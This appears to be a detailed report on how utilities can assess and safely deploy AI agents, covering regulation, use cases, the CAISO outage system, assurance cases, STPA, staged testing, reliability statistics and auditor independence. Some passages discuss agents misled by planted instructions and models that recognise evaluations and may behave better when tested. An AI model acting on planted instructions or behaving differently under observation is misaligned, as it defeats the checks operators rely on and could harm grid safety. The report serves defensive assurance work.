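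The Australian review suggests a "failure to prevent" offence, comparable to the one Australia already has for foreign bribery. A company would commit it if its model did harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent that harm. Prosecutors would no longer have to prove that anyone intended the break-in. The dispute would instead be over whether the company's precautions were reasonable, so a developer would need records of them. The government has promised only to consider the idea.

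### Does voluntary advice change anything?

On 1 May 2026, six agencies advised developers to build in containment and test agents in sandboxes. Seven weeks later, OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal, a sequence that critics of voluntary advice can cite. In November, the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified gaps in the UK's powers in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), including gaps in access to models, independent checks of safety claims, incident reporting and the power to stop a system.

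Seven weeks is a short time to judge any guidance, and binding hacking laws did not prevent the breach either. Guidance can also gain force indirectly if insurers make it a condition of cover or customers write it into contracts, and a court deciding whether a utility was careless may ask why it ignored six security agencies. Guidance can also be issued quickly, as when the UK's NCSC published its interim guidance within weeks of the summer's incidents.

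Contracts and the threat of lawsuits offer the least protection where it is most needed. A developer running an internal experiment has no customer to insist on a contract, and a victim cannot sue over a break-in it doesn't know about. Binding rules are therefore easier to justify for incident reporting than for the design of a utility's agent, because a design rule could quickly become outdated and the utility bears much of the loss from its own mistakes.

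### Are the rules too slow?

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025), before ChatGPT existed. The Act's rules for critical infrastructure will take effect more than six years after it was proposed. The British committee concludes that the most capable models are advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks.

One reply is that starting sooner would not have helped, because companies cannot follow rules without standards that explain how. FEDIL gives this as a reason for the delay, along with the need for national authorities to be in place. By contrast, Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the changes are largely cosmetic and only buy the EU time. If she is right, the EU will face the same dispute again in 2027.

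A rule can cover AI agents without mentioning them. NIS2 and the grid standards restrict access to systems regardless of the kind of software involved, so they would also apply to future products. Such rules fail where they assume a human being, as with background checks or proof of intent, and where the only organisation that knows about an incident has no duty to report it. Lawmakers could fix these gaps with narrow amendments, without predicting what future agents will do.

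## Which uses remain open, and what does caution cost?

Few binding rules govern where an agent may work, so the utility must decide most cases itself. The agencies' advice to keep agents to "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" only partly helps, because many useful tasks at a utility meet one condition and fail the other. Searching a manual is low-risk, for example, but the manual may describe the site's defenses. For each proposed use, the utility can ask more specifically what data the agent would read, what it could change, which outside systems it would connect to, how bad an error would be, and whether staff could undo it.

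### Five uses at one utility

The table applies these questions to five uses. It assumes that the utility runs the model on site and gives it only the access the job needs.

| Use | Data it reads | What it can change | Outside connections | A bad error | Can staff undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching manuals | Suppliers' manuals, internal procedures | Nothing | None | A technician follows the wrong procedure | Yes, until someone acts on the answer |
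| Predicting failures from exported data | Sensor history, repair records | Nothing | None | A failing transformer goes uninspected | Yes, until the transformer fails |
| Patching office computers | Software inventory, security settings | Every office computer | Software vendors' update servers | Thousands of computers stop working | Usually, unless they no longer start |
| Advising a control room | Grid data, outage plans, procedures | Nothing directly | None | An operator disconnects the wrong line | Sometimes not |
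| Setting equipment directly | Live process readings | Physical equipment | None | Injury, damage or a blackout | Often not |

In each case, one constraint would still restrict the agent after the utility had dealt with the others.

The constraint on searching manuals is the sensitivity of the data. A supplier's manual is often public, but the utility's own procedures and network diagrams would help an attacker for years. The utility could let a hosted model search the public manuals and keep the rest on site. Wrong answers are easier to handle, because the software can show the technician the original page next to the answer.

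The limit on using AI to predict equipment failures is the harm an unnoticed error could do. The task needs a predictive model rather than an agent, and the data can stay on site. If the utility keeps its ordinary alarms and inspections, a missed prediction leaves it no worse off than before, but the model becomes dangerous when managers cut inspections because it seems reliable. Even a model that predicted nine of a year's ten transformer failures could plausibly have a true detection rate as low as 55%.

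The limit on using an agent to patch office computers is whether staff can undo a bad change. An agent that can update every computer can also break them all, and so could an attacker who misled it. The utility can limit both dangers by letting the agent propose a patch while ordinary software installs it in stages. With 5,000 computers, the software might start with 50 and continue only if they still work the next morning.

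How far an AI agent can advise a control room depends on how much time the operator has to check the advice. An engineer reviewing tomorrow's maintenance plan can run the usual calculations before accepting a recommendation, so this use remains open as long as a person makes the decision. An operator who has 30 seconds to respond to a fault can't check the advice, and will either ignore it or trust it blindly. During an emergency, an agent could still find the right page of a procedure.

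Direct control of equipment is a poor use for AI agents because its effects can't be reliably reversed. CISA and ASD's ACSC allow for some AI control with a person in the loop, and small predictive models already run in some controllers. But a utility has no good reason to use a language model for this job when a conventional controller can do it.

### California's outage agents

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's high-voltage grid, uses language-model agents daily. They help staff review "outages", mostly requests to take a power plant or line out of service for maintenance. The supplier, Open Access Technology International (OATI), calls the system Genie.

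CAISO also coordinates reliability for much of the western United States. In that role it receives more than 500 new outage requests a day for generators and 200 for transmission equipment, and analysts spend about 40 hours reviewing one day's outages. These figures come from *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* by Khuhro, a senior vice president at OATI, whose account draws on a July 2026 panel where a CAISO representative presented the work.

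Genie has several agents. One analyses the next day's requests overnight, compares them with past outages and flags anomalies. Another answers questions about operating procedures and cites its sources. A third watches critical outages and alerts staff when conditions change. Some agents start automatically in response to events. Human reviewers keep the final authority to approve outages and can see the evidence behind each recommendation.

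Khuhro reports that the nightly analysis covers more than 500 requests in under eight minutes. Reviewers still have to read the results and decide, so this does not mean that CAISO saves 40 hours a day. He gives no figure for how often Genie misses a conflict between two outages. The miss rate matters more than the speed, because a reviewer who starts from Genie's report may look less closely at requests it did not flag.

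Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* is an outside account of the 2025 trial. OATI first met more than 200 CAISO staff to learn how they worked. CAISO's operators then tested four agents one at a time, because OATI did not want to discover where a large system made things up only after releasing it. A CAISO adviser said of the technology, "I don't want to overhype it."

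Genie fits the classification well. It advises a control room, but mostly about the next day, so reviewers have time to check its advice. It runs in OATI's own data centres, which already held CAISO's data, so no other company gained access to that data. A utility without a supplier that already holds its data would find this arrangement harder to copy.

### Other systems in the power industry

Most of the other language-model systems that grid engineers have described are still at the research stage. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), now called the National Laboratory of the Rockies, developed eGridGPT to advise control-room operators. In its report, NREL describes eGridGPT as the first research effort to apply language models to decisions in a power grid control room. The system combines a language model with a grid simulation so that it can test a suggestion before an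 operator sees it.

NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) lists possible uses, including studies of 1,000 outage scenarios in 30 minutes and help with floods of 1,000 alarms an hour. An operator who receives an alarm every 3.6 seconds needs some kind of filter, but one that hides an important alarm would make things worse.

At the July panel, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory described agents that call conventional power-flow software and use it to check their recommendations. The laboratory's researchers also said that language models used for this work invent types of data and sometimes ignore instructions. The Electric Power Research Institute described designs that keep operational data separate from the model, or run an open-weight model on site when the operator accepts no outside connection. In the institute's vision of a future control room, people keep manual control.

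Utilities have more experience with simpler AI. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) mentions its use in inspecting facilities, modelling outages and customer service. New York's regulator will now require utilities to report on their AI twice a year, according to *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (The News International, 2026). These reports could provide a rare record of deployments that doesn't depend on what suppliers choose to publicise.

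None of these grid systems lets a language model operate physical equipment, but other kinds of AI already do so. Google announced in 2018 that an AI system was directly controlling the cooling in several of its data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and the system chose among those that met its safety constraints. The local control system then checked each instruction against its own limits, and staff could take back control at any time. This worked because the system chose among a fixed set of settings and a separate controller could block them. An agent that reads web pages and can call many tools is much harder to confine.

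We can't infer much about banks or hospitals from the power industry's caution, because a mistake in those settings moves money or affects a patient, and staff have different ways to reverse it. The same five questions would apply, but the answers could differ.

### How often do security concerns stop a project?

Surveys give a rough idea of how many organisations restrict AI. Cisco's *2024 Data Privacy Benchmark Study* surveyed about 2,600 privacy and security professionals in 12 countries. Of these, 27% said their organisation had banned generative AI, at least temporarily, and 63% said it limited what data staff could enter.

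These figures are a poor guide to agents in 2026. The survey dates from a time when most staff used chatbots, and its respondents worked on privacy and security, so they may have noticed restrictions more than their colleagues did. Cisco also sells security products. A company that bans a tool for three months loses less than one that cancels a finished project.

The evidence for utilities is thinner. The two obstacles Wilden reports are uneven outputs and poor audit trails. A better model might fix the uneven outputs, and the utility can fix the audit trails itself by recording what a system read and did.

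The harm from refusing a project is also hard to see. A break-in leads to an investigation and perhaps a news story, but nobody investigates when a transformer fails because no agent was there to notice a bulletin. Managers who see only the losses from break-ins will tend to be too cautious. A utility could correct for this by recording why it refused a project and checking a year later whether the project would have prevented any of that year's failures.

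### More flaws than people can fix

Attackers can still use AI agents against a utility that keeps agents out of its own systems. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* warns that attackers use AI to study targets, write attack tools and analyse stolen data. The agency says this shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its first use in an attack, but gives no figures.

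The number of known flaws has grown very quickly. More than 100,000 had received an official number by mid-November 2026, over twice the total for all of 2025, reports Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*. The security company VulnCheck says researchers found most of them with the help of AI. (VulnCheck's own count of published flaws on 9 November was 93,450, so the exact total depends on the method.)

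This growth reaches utilities as patches. In July 2026, Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws, up from 309 a year earlier, and Microsoft disclosed 642, almost five times as many as a year earlier, according to *L'IA débusque deux fois plus de failles de sécurité que l'an dernier* (Olivier, 2026). If one employee at a utility spent five minutes deciding whether each of these 2,091 flaws mattered, the work would take 174 hours, or about a month of full-time work, and by then the next month's patches would have arrived.

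Software developers have the same problem earlier in the process. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives outside organisations access to its strongest models to find and fix flaws in important software. The company's public dashboard listed 37,966 possible flaws by 2 November. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, breaks down the 7,349 that Anthropic had entered in its public register:

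| Status on 2 November | Number |
|---|---|
| Reported to the software's maintainers, with no fix recorded | 4,866 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported to the maintainers | 193 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the register gained only 15 fixes in two months, while the number of possible flaws rose by almost 12,000.

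The register probably understates the project's usefulness. It covers only open-source software, so it omits fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make in their own products (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). VulnCheck found 442 numbered flaws credited to Anthropic, twice the number that the register marks as fixed. Many of the entries are recent, so maintainers have had little time to respond.

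Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company's capacity to check findings by hand as the bottleneck. It had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000. Anthropic has since sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them, which moves the work of checking to volunteers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports by early November. They rejected 19 and confirmed six, all of low severity.

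For the utility, this supports using agents to sort and fix flaws more than to find new ones, since it already has more known flaws than its staff can handle.

### Agents in cyber defence

Australia's cyber agency makes this case even though it helped write the strict advice of May 2026. On 24 July, in response to the Hugging Face break-in, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) said that agents could become "a powerful force multiplier" for defenders. It encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI for security, starting with lower-risk uses and adding autonomy as their confidence and safeguards improve.

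According to the agency's longer guidance, such agents could find forgotten devices on a network, decide which patches matter most, pick out the serious alerts from thousands, and show how an attacker might combine several minor weaknesses. During an attack, they could carry out several prepared responses at once. The agency would limit autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible", and would have a person approve destructive changes such as restoring a system from a backup.

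At the utility, an agent could disconnect an office laptop that contacts a known malicious server. If the agent is wrong, one employee loses an hour. The agent should not disconnect the work-order system during a storm, even though staff could reconnect it just as quickly, because crews need it then. Whoever writes a list of preapproved actions therefore has to specify when each one applies.

The agency's advice is hard to reconcile with the "non-sensitive" limit it supported in May. In one of its fictional scenarios, an AI model with "relatively broad permissions" reads an organisation's system designs, access rights and known flaws to find the best ways to break in. Its findings would be among a utility's most sensitive documents, so this agent should run on site with no way to send data out.

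The guidance also contains no measured results. The agency tells buyers to ask vendors for evidence from real operations, such as how much faster staff detect an attack, and its own optimistic claims should meet the same standard.

### Staff who use agents anyway

A refusal may also push staff towards tools the utility can't see. In a 2024 survey of 31,000 people in 31 countries, Microsoft and LinkedIn found that 78% of those who used AI at work brought their own tools. In Cisco's survey, 48% of respondents said they had entered non-public company information into generative AI tools.

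A planner who wants to save an hour a day but can't get an approved agent might connect a work account to an outside agent, as the Vercel employee did. That agent would then have access to the utility's email without the gate, logs or contract the utility would have required for an approved one.

Still, neither survey shows that refusals cause unapproved use. Some of these employees may have worked for companies with no policy, and others may have preferred their own tool to the approved one. Microsoft also benefits from the finding because it sells AI tools that companies approve for their employees.

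The Australian agency advises organisations to keep sensitive information out of unapproved AI tools, including consumer services. A ban alone is unlikely to achieve this. The utility could also block outside apps from connecting to work accounts. It could offer staff an approved tool for searching manuals, which would meet some of the demand for AI at little risk.

### Replies to the case for speed

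Attackers use few flaws, about 1.4% according to VulnCheck, so the total number exaggerates the danger. *Les failles de sécurité détectées par l'IA ne s'avèrent pas plus faciles* reports a similar rate, 1.3%, for flaws that AI found. Of the 442 flaws Anthropic was credited with finding, attackers had used two.

A constant share is only partly reassuring, because if the total number of flaws doubles, the number that attackers use also doubles, from fewer than 700 to about 1,400. Nobody knows in advance which flaws those will be. A utility can first patch the flaws that attackers are known to be using, but a flaw becomes known this way only after some organisation has been attacked.

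Patching faster can also cause outages. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty automatic update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed procedures. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not start properly, so staff had to repair them by hand. No AI agent was involved, but one that installed patches everywhere as soon as they appeared could cause the same kind of outage, so the utility should install them in stages.

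Simpler automation can also do much of the work. An ordinary inventory program can discard every patch for software the utility doesn't own, which would remove most of those 174 hours of reading. Patch-management software already installs updates in stages and stops when computers fail. CISA and ASD's ACSC give the same advice for operational technology.

An agent could still do the work that rules handle badly, such as reading a vague description of a flaw and judging whether it matters on a network like the utility's. It would not need permission to install anything, because a person or ordinary software would act on its ranking of flaws. It should run on site because it would read sensitive data. If it ranked a flaw too low, the utility would patch that flaw late, as it already does with many others.

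## What evidence should an operator have before giving an agent access?

Before the utility connects its maintenance agent, it needs evidence about that agent using its own tools on the utility's network. A supplier's demonstration or a good benchmark score provides only part of that evidence. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation have long had to decide when test reports are sufficient, and they have a method for doing so.

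### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a written argument that links a claim about a system's safety to the evidence for it. Engineers call it a safety case when it deals only with physical harm. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and they have since spread to cars, health care and high-rise buildings.

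The argument linking the evidence to a safety claim matters as much as the evidence itself. If a report shows that the agent ignored 500 planted instructions, someone still has to explain why those instructions resemble what a real attacker would write, and what would happen if the next one worked. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template for AI systems that omits this argument and attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no new risk of cyberattack.

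They also criticise AI developers for relying mainly on tests in which the finished model did nothing bad. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and test flights are only one part of the case for its safety. Similarly, the utility's decision to keep the sensor history away from any agent with web access is better evidence of safety than a later test in which nothing leaked.

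A safety case can also become paperwork to justify a decision already made, which engineers call "paper safety". In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. In his official review (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that the people who wrote it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has a related worry about safety cases for AI, and would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. His worry is reasonable, because someone whose job is to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. The utility could ask someone outside the project to write the strongest case against connecting the agent.

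Safety cases are also harder to apply to AI agents. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that engineers designed them for deterministic systems with a clear specification. According to *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), traditional cases also assume that the system and the evidence stay fairly stable and that people manage any changes. A supplier can replace an agent's model overnight, so the agent's assurance case needs an expiry date and a list of events that end it early.

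### A case for the maintenance agent

The example below uses the redesigned agent, in which one agent reads the web and another analyses sensor data. It assumes that the analysing agent's model runs on site. The utility's top claim might be: "For the next 12 months, at one depot, the agent adds no more than an agreed risk of a data leak, an injury or a power cut."

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Weakest link |
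|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings cannot leave through the agent | Network settings; failed attempts to send data out from the agent's own machine | Someone later adds a connection for convenience |
| No order takes equipment out of service without a planner's approval | A proof or exhaustive test of the gate that checks orders | The planner approves without reading |
| The agent cannot reach control equipment | Inspection of the one-way link; failed attempts to cross it | A vendor's forgotten remote connection |
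| Maintenance is at least as reliable as before | A trial that compares the agent's choices with the planners'; alarms and routine inspections that continue unchanged | Transformers fail too rarely for a short trial to show much |
| Staff can stop the agent and work without it | Timed drills | Planners lose practice |

The claim about reliable maintenance is the weakest, because it depends most on the model's judgement. If the depot loses two transformers a year, a one-year trial provides almost no evidence of how often the agent overlooks a failing one. The claim therefore relies on the alarms and routine inspections, and the utility has to review the case if managers cut them.

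The case also depends on these five claims covering every important way the agent could cause harm, so the utility needs to search systematically for any it has missed.

### Threat modelling and STPA

To model threats, the utility lists what it wants to protect, who might want to damage or steal it, and how they could get to it. For the maintenance agent, the possible attackers would include a stranger who can publish a web page, a thief inside a supplier's systems and an employee with a work account. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend using public catalogues of attacks on AI, such as MITRE ATLAS, so that the team does not have to think of every attack itself. For each threat, the utility should be able to name a safeguard and a test of that safeguard.

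System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also finds harm that needs no attacker and no broken part. It looks for unsafe interactions, including those between components that all work as designed. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) outlines the method, which has four steps:

1. The team lists the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses.
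2. It draws a diagram of who or what controls what, and which information comes back.
3. It examines each command and asks how that command could be unsafe.
4. It works out what could cause each unsafe command, and writes rules to prevent it.

For the third step, *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses a checklist of ways a command can fail: it can be missing, wrong, badly timed or out of sequence, or it can last too long or stop too early.

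This checklist would reveal a problem with the redesigned agent's daily limit on automatic inspections. Suppose a supplier publishes a bulletin about a common fan on Monday morning. The reading agent reports it, the analysing agent finds 30 transformers with that fan, and the software orders inspections until it reaches the limit. An urgent inspection of an overheating transformer then has to wait until Tuesday. Every component worked correctly, so a search for faulty components would find nothing. The utility can solve the problem by giving urgent orders their own allowance.

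Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) apply the same approach to a calendar agent in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*. A user books a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells colleagues why, which reveals the appointment. The researchers start from what users value (here, privacy), identify how the agent could violate it, and arrive at a rule that software can enforce: no email may contain data that should be kept private from its recipient. They then checked a formal model of the agent. The checker quickly found leaks when the model had no such rules, but after the rules were added it found none in any sequence of steps up to a set length. This is a preliminary result about a model of the software, so a working product could still contain mistakes.

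Doshi and colleagues also say that some high-stakes settings may call for excluding agents altogether. The utility should keep that option open, because an analysis that can only end in approval is a formality.

STPA takes a lot of work. A small system with five components and 20 commands can produce 80 unsafe commands and 320 scenarios, according to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*. At 15 minutes each, reviewing the scenarios would take 80 hours. A language model can draft the scenarios, but *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such tools and finds new hazards, such as a report that goes out before anyone has resolved its errors. STPA also has a short record with agents, because researchers have only recently started to apply it to the most advanced AI, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*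 (2026).

### Tests in stages

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to test first on equipment meant for testing, where even a crude simulation can reveal faults quickly. More realistic tests outside production come next, including "hardware in the loop" tests, in which real equipment runs a simulated process. For an AI system that controls a town's pumps, engineers could connect the real pump controller to a computer that calculates the water level, so a mistake would affect only the simulation. The system should enter production, for further tests, only after it has performed well enough in the earlier ones.

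The maintenance agent controls no machinery, so its test site would be a copy of the work-order system that cannot reach the crews. Attack testing also belongs at this stage, and the testers should know the agent's design and have time to adapt their attacks. They can also replace the model with a short program that makes the most harmful requests it can, to check that the gate blocks them. They can then attack the real model to measure smaller problems, such as how often a planted bulletin leads to a pointless inspection.

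The utility can then release the agent in phases, as ASD's ACSC and its partners advise. It should set the conditions for widening or withdrawing access before anyone has a reason to bend them. The numbers below are illustrative. A "serious error" is an order for the wrong transformer or a failure to act on a clear warning.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Result needed to move on | Result that sends it back |
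|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts | Write orders that nobody carries out | 300 cases in a row without a serious error | Any serious error restarts the count |
| Approval | Propose orders at one depot, where a planner approves each one | 1,000 cases in a row without a serious error | Four serious errors in 100 cases |
| Limited autonomy | File up to ten routine inspections a day at that depot | 3,000 cases in a row without a serious error | Any serious error |
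| Wider use | Do the same at other depots | Separate results for each new depot | Any serious error at that depot |

Some events should end the agent's work at any stage, such as a sensor reading found outside the network, an unapproved outage order, or a log that stops recording. Software would then cut off the agent's access and return its work to the planners.

The threshold of four errors comes from the earlier test results. After 300 clean drafts, the utility can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%. If the rate were exactly 1%, four or more errors in 100 cases would occur only about 2% of the time, so that many errors would suggest that conditions have changed. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) similarly proposes using a tested limit on failures as the baseline for a monitor that can trigger a fallback.

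Operators also need to decide how the AI gets control back after losing it. In the telecoms design in *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (2025), a monitor switches to a trusted system when the AI violates a critical requirement, and switches back when the AI recovers. The utility would do better to let a person decide when to restore control, because an intermittent fault could otherwise switch the agent on and off all day.

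### What 3,000 clean runs prove

If an agent's true failure rate is p, the probability that it completes n test runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. This probability falls below 5% when p is higher than about 3/n, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows at 1,000 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | About 100 a day |
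| 300 | 1% | 10 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 a day |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 every 2.7 years |

An agent that completes 3,000 test runs without failing may never fail, but the tests can't rule out one failure a day. If it fails once during the tests, the upper bound on its failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of runs, so the utility would need about 4,700 runs to support the same 0.1% bound.

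The formula assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real work. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates the choice of a task from the agent's repeated attempts at it. For example, 3,000 runs might be 100 attempts at each of 30 tasks. If the agent either always succeeds or always fails at a given task, the utility has only 30 independent results, and the bound is about 10% instead of 0.1%. The stages above therefore need cases with different transformers and faults.

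Small samples also make it hard to tell whether an agent has passed. *AgentAssay* (2026) adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", for results compatible with both passing and failing. With a pass mark of 85% and 50 trials, an agent that succeeds 48 times passes on a standard 95% interval. With 47 successes (94%), the result is inconclusive because the agent's true success rate could be as low as 83.5%.

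Comparing two versions of an agent also takes repeated testing. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds that scores vary from run to run, and that detecting an improvement of two percentage points takes about nine runs of the whole test for each agent, while detecting one point takes 36. One run of each version is therefore very weak evidence for a supplier's claim that the new one is "1% better".

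Such fine distinctions don't matter yet for some agents. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of simulated business tasks, Claude Opus 5 complied with 121 of 165 safety checks (73.3%). A utility that saw a result like this would need to improve its safeguards or give the agent an easier job before running more tests.

### How functional safety compares

Functional safety sets much stricter targets. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the most demanding. Intertek (2026), which certifies equipment, explains that the targets depend on how often a safety function has to act. A function that works continuously has a limit on dangerous failures per hour, while one that acts rarely has a limit on the probability that it fails when needed.

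An annex to the standard states how long a clean record pre-existing software needs. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reprint its table. These are the figures for 95% confidence:

| Level | Continuous use: dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Rare use: probability of failure when needed | Failure-free uses needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
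| SIL 1 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 3 million | 1% to 10% | 300 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 30 million | 0.1% to 1% | 3,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 300 million | 0.01% to 0.1% | 30,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million | 3 billion | 0.001% to 0.01% | 300,000 |

At SIL 2, a continuous function must have fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing even this through testing alone would take about 3 million failure-free hours by the 3/n rule, or 340 years for one unit. The annex calls for ten times as long, apparently because it uses the stricter end of the range.

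The right-hand columns show that the 3,000 clean runs would satisfy the annex for a SIL 2 function that seldom acts. At a 0.1% failure rate, a valve that opens once a year would fail about once in 1,000 years, while an agent that runs 1,000 times a day would fail about once a day. An operator therefore has to know how often an agent will act before deciding what failure rate is acceptable.

Running 1,000 copies at once would cut 340 years to about four months. Daniels and Tudor object that running a million copies for an hour each is little evidence of what happens in the second hour. For example, a program that cannot handle 29 February could run for 35,040 hours without a failure, from 1 March 2016 through 28 February 2020, and then fail the next day.

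They even dispute that such statistics apply to software at all, because a program given the same conditions fails in the same way every time. The usual reply is that nobody can predict when those conditions will arise, so failures look random from outside. Engineers have used statistical testing on a nuclear reactor's protection system, where the target was modest enough to reach. The reply is somewhat stronger for language models, because their developers build randomness into the output. But the 29 February example applies to agents too, since an agent may work well for months and then fail when a supplier changes the layout of its bulletins.

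Makers of safety equipment cannot wait 340 years either, so they rely on simple designs, known failure rates for parts, backup components and a strict development process. A large language model has little of this, which is a good reason to keep it out of any function that needs a SIL. The maintenance agent does not need a SIL as long as the alarms and safety systems work without the agent.

### Proofs about the software around the model

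Testing checks only a sample of a model's behavior, but a proof about the gate can cover every request the model could make, because the model acts only through requests in a fixed format and the gate is ordinary software.

Suppose the gate forwards an order only if its type is "inspection" or it carries a planner's approval. Then no request can get an unapproved outage order through, no matter who wrote it or why. A computer can check this for every possible request, which no number of tests can do.

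In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) apply this idea to PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents. They treat the model as a source of arbitrary requests and use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to prove that the framework follows its policy whatever the model requests. The proof doesn't depend on the model's honesty or ability, so it remains valid when the utility changes the model.

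The proof holds only if every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the framework, so a forgotten network connection would defeat it. The policy must also be right. If the utility classifies a job as an inspection but crews have to switch off the transformer to do it, the gate will let the order through. The proof doesn't cover truthfulness, so a permitted order can still rest on a false reason. It also doesn't cover flaws in the operating system, and Moon and Varshney cite one in Linux that went unnoticed for nearly a decade. They therefore recommend running the framework inside a sandbox as well.

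In the assurance case, the utility can therefore prove much of its claim about outage orders but can only test its claim about good maintenance. It should design the agent so that preventing the worst outcomes depends on claims it can prove.

### Why test results go out of date

The tests by Nasr and colleagues showed that attackers adapt to defences, so a clean result applies only to the attacks that testers tried. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) adds that clean tests before approval cannot rule out an attacker who acts only afterwards, so checks have to continue while the agent is in use.

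The model may also behave differently when it is under test, as ASD's ACSC and its partners warn. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Shown one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A model that recognises a test could behave better in it, though it will not necessarily do so. The utility can reduce this problem during the drafting stage by giving the agent real readings and its normal tools, so that its input is the same as in ordinary work.

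The agencies say that current evaluations may also be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly capture real conditions. For example, one supplier may write "inspect the cooling fan" and another "a fan check is advisable", and an agent might act on only one of them. Testers should therefore word each bulletin in several ways, but count the versions as one task so that the sample doesn't look larger than it is.

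A model update can void much of the evidence. Daniels and Tudor say a clean record applies only to the version that produced it, on the same hardware and in the same kind of use. At ten inspections a day, the 3,000 cases in the third stage would take at least 300 days. Anthropic announced the successor to Claude Fable 5.1 about two months after publishing that model's test results. A utility that uses a hosted model may not finish those cases before the provider withdraws the version.

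Running the model on site helps because the utility then decides when to update it. It also helps to separate the evidence that depends on the model from the evidence that does not. A new model does not affect the one-way link, the proof about the gate or the stop drills, so the utility has to repeat only the tests of the model's judgement. It could return the agent to the approval stage during those tests.

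### Who should check?

The people who build a system tend to overlook its weaknesses, so an outsider should examine the case for giving it access. Johnson reports that the US guidance of October 2026 encourages leading AI companies to work with "independent, external auditors". Critics say that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on small organisations such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the two companies don't hire established cybersecurity firms.

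Some critics doubt that these organisations are independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long been concerned about AI.

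The AI Evaluator Forum has published conditions for evaluator independence called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds large gaps in them. The employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also points out that evaluators who hope to be invited back have a reason to be lenient, and AEF-1 cannot prevent this. The same incentive affects any auditor that needs the company's consent, including a large security firm.

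Outside assessors are also limited by how much access they get. OpenAI signed agreements with four of them on 16 November, but *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says this falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman pledged in September. A proposal in Massachusetts would give auditors early access to models and the power to question companies, but *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that too few people have the skills to staff such a system. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) adds that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

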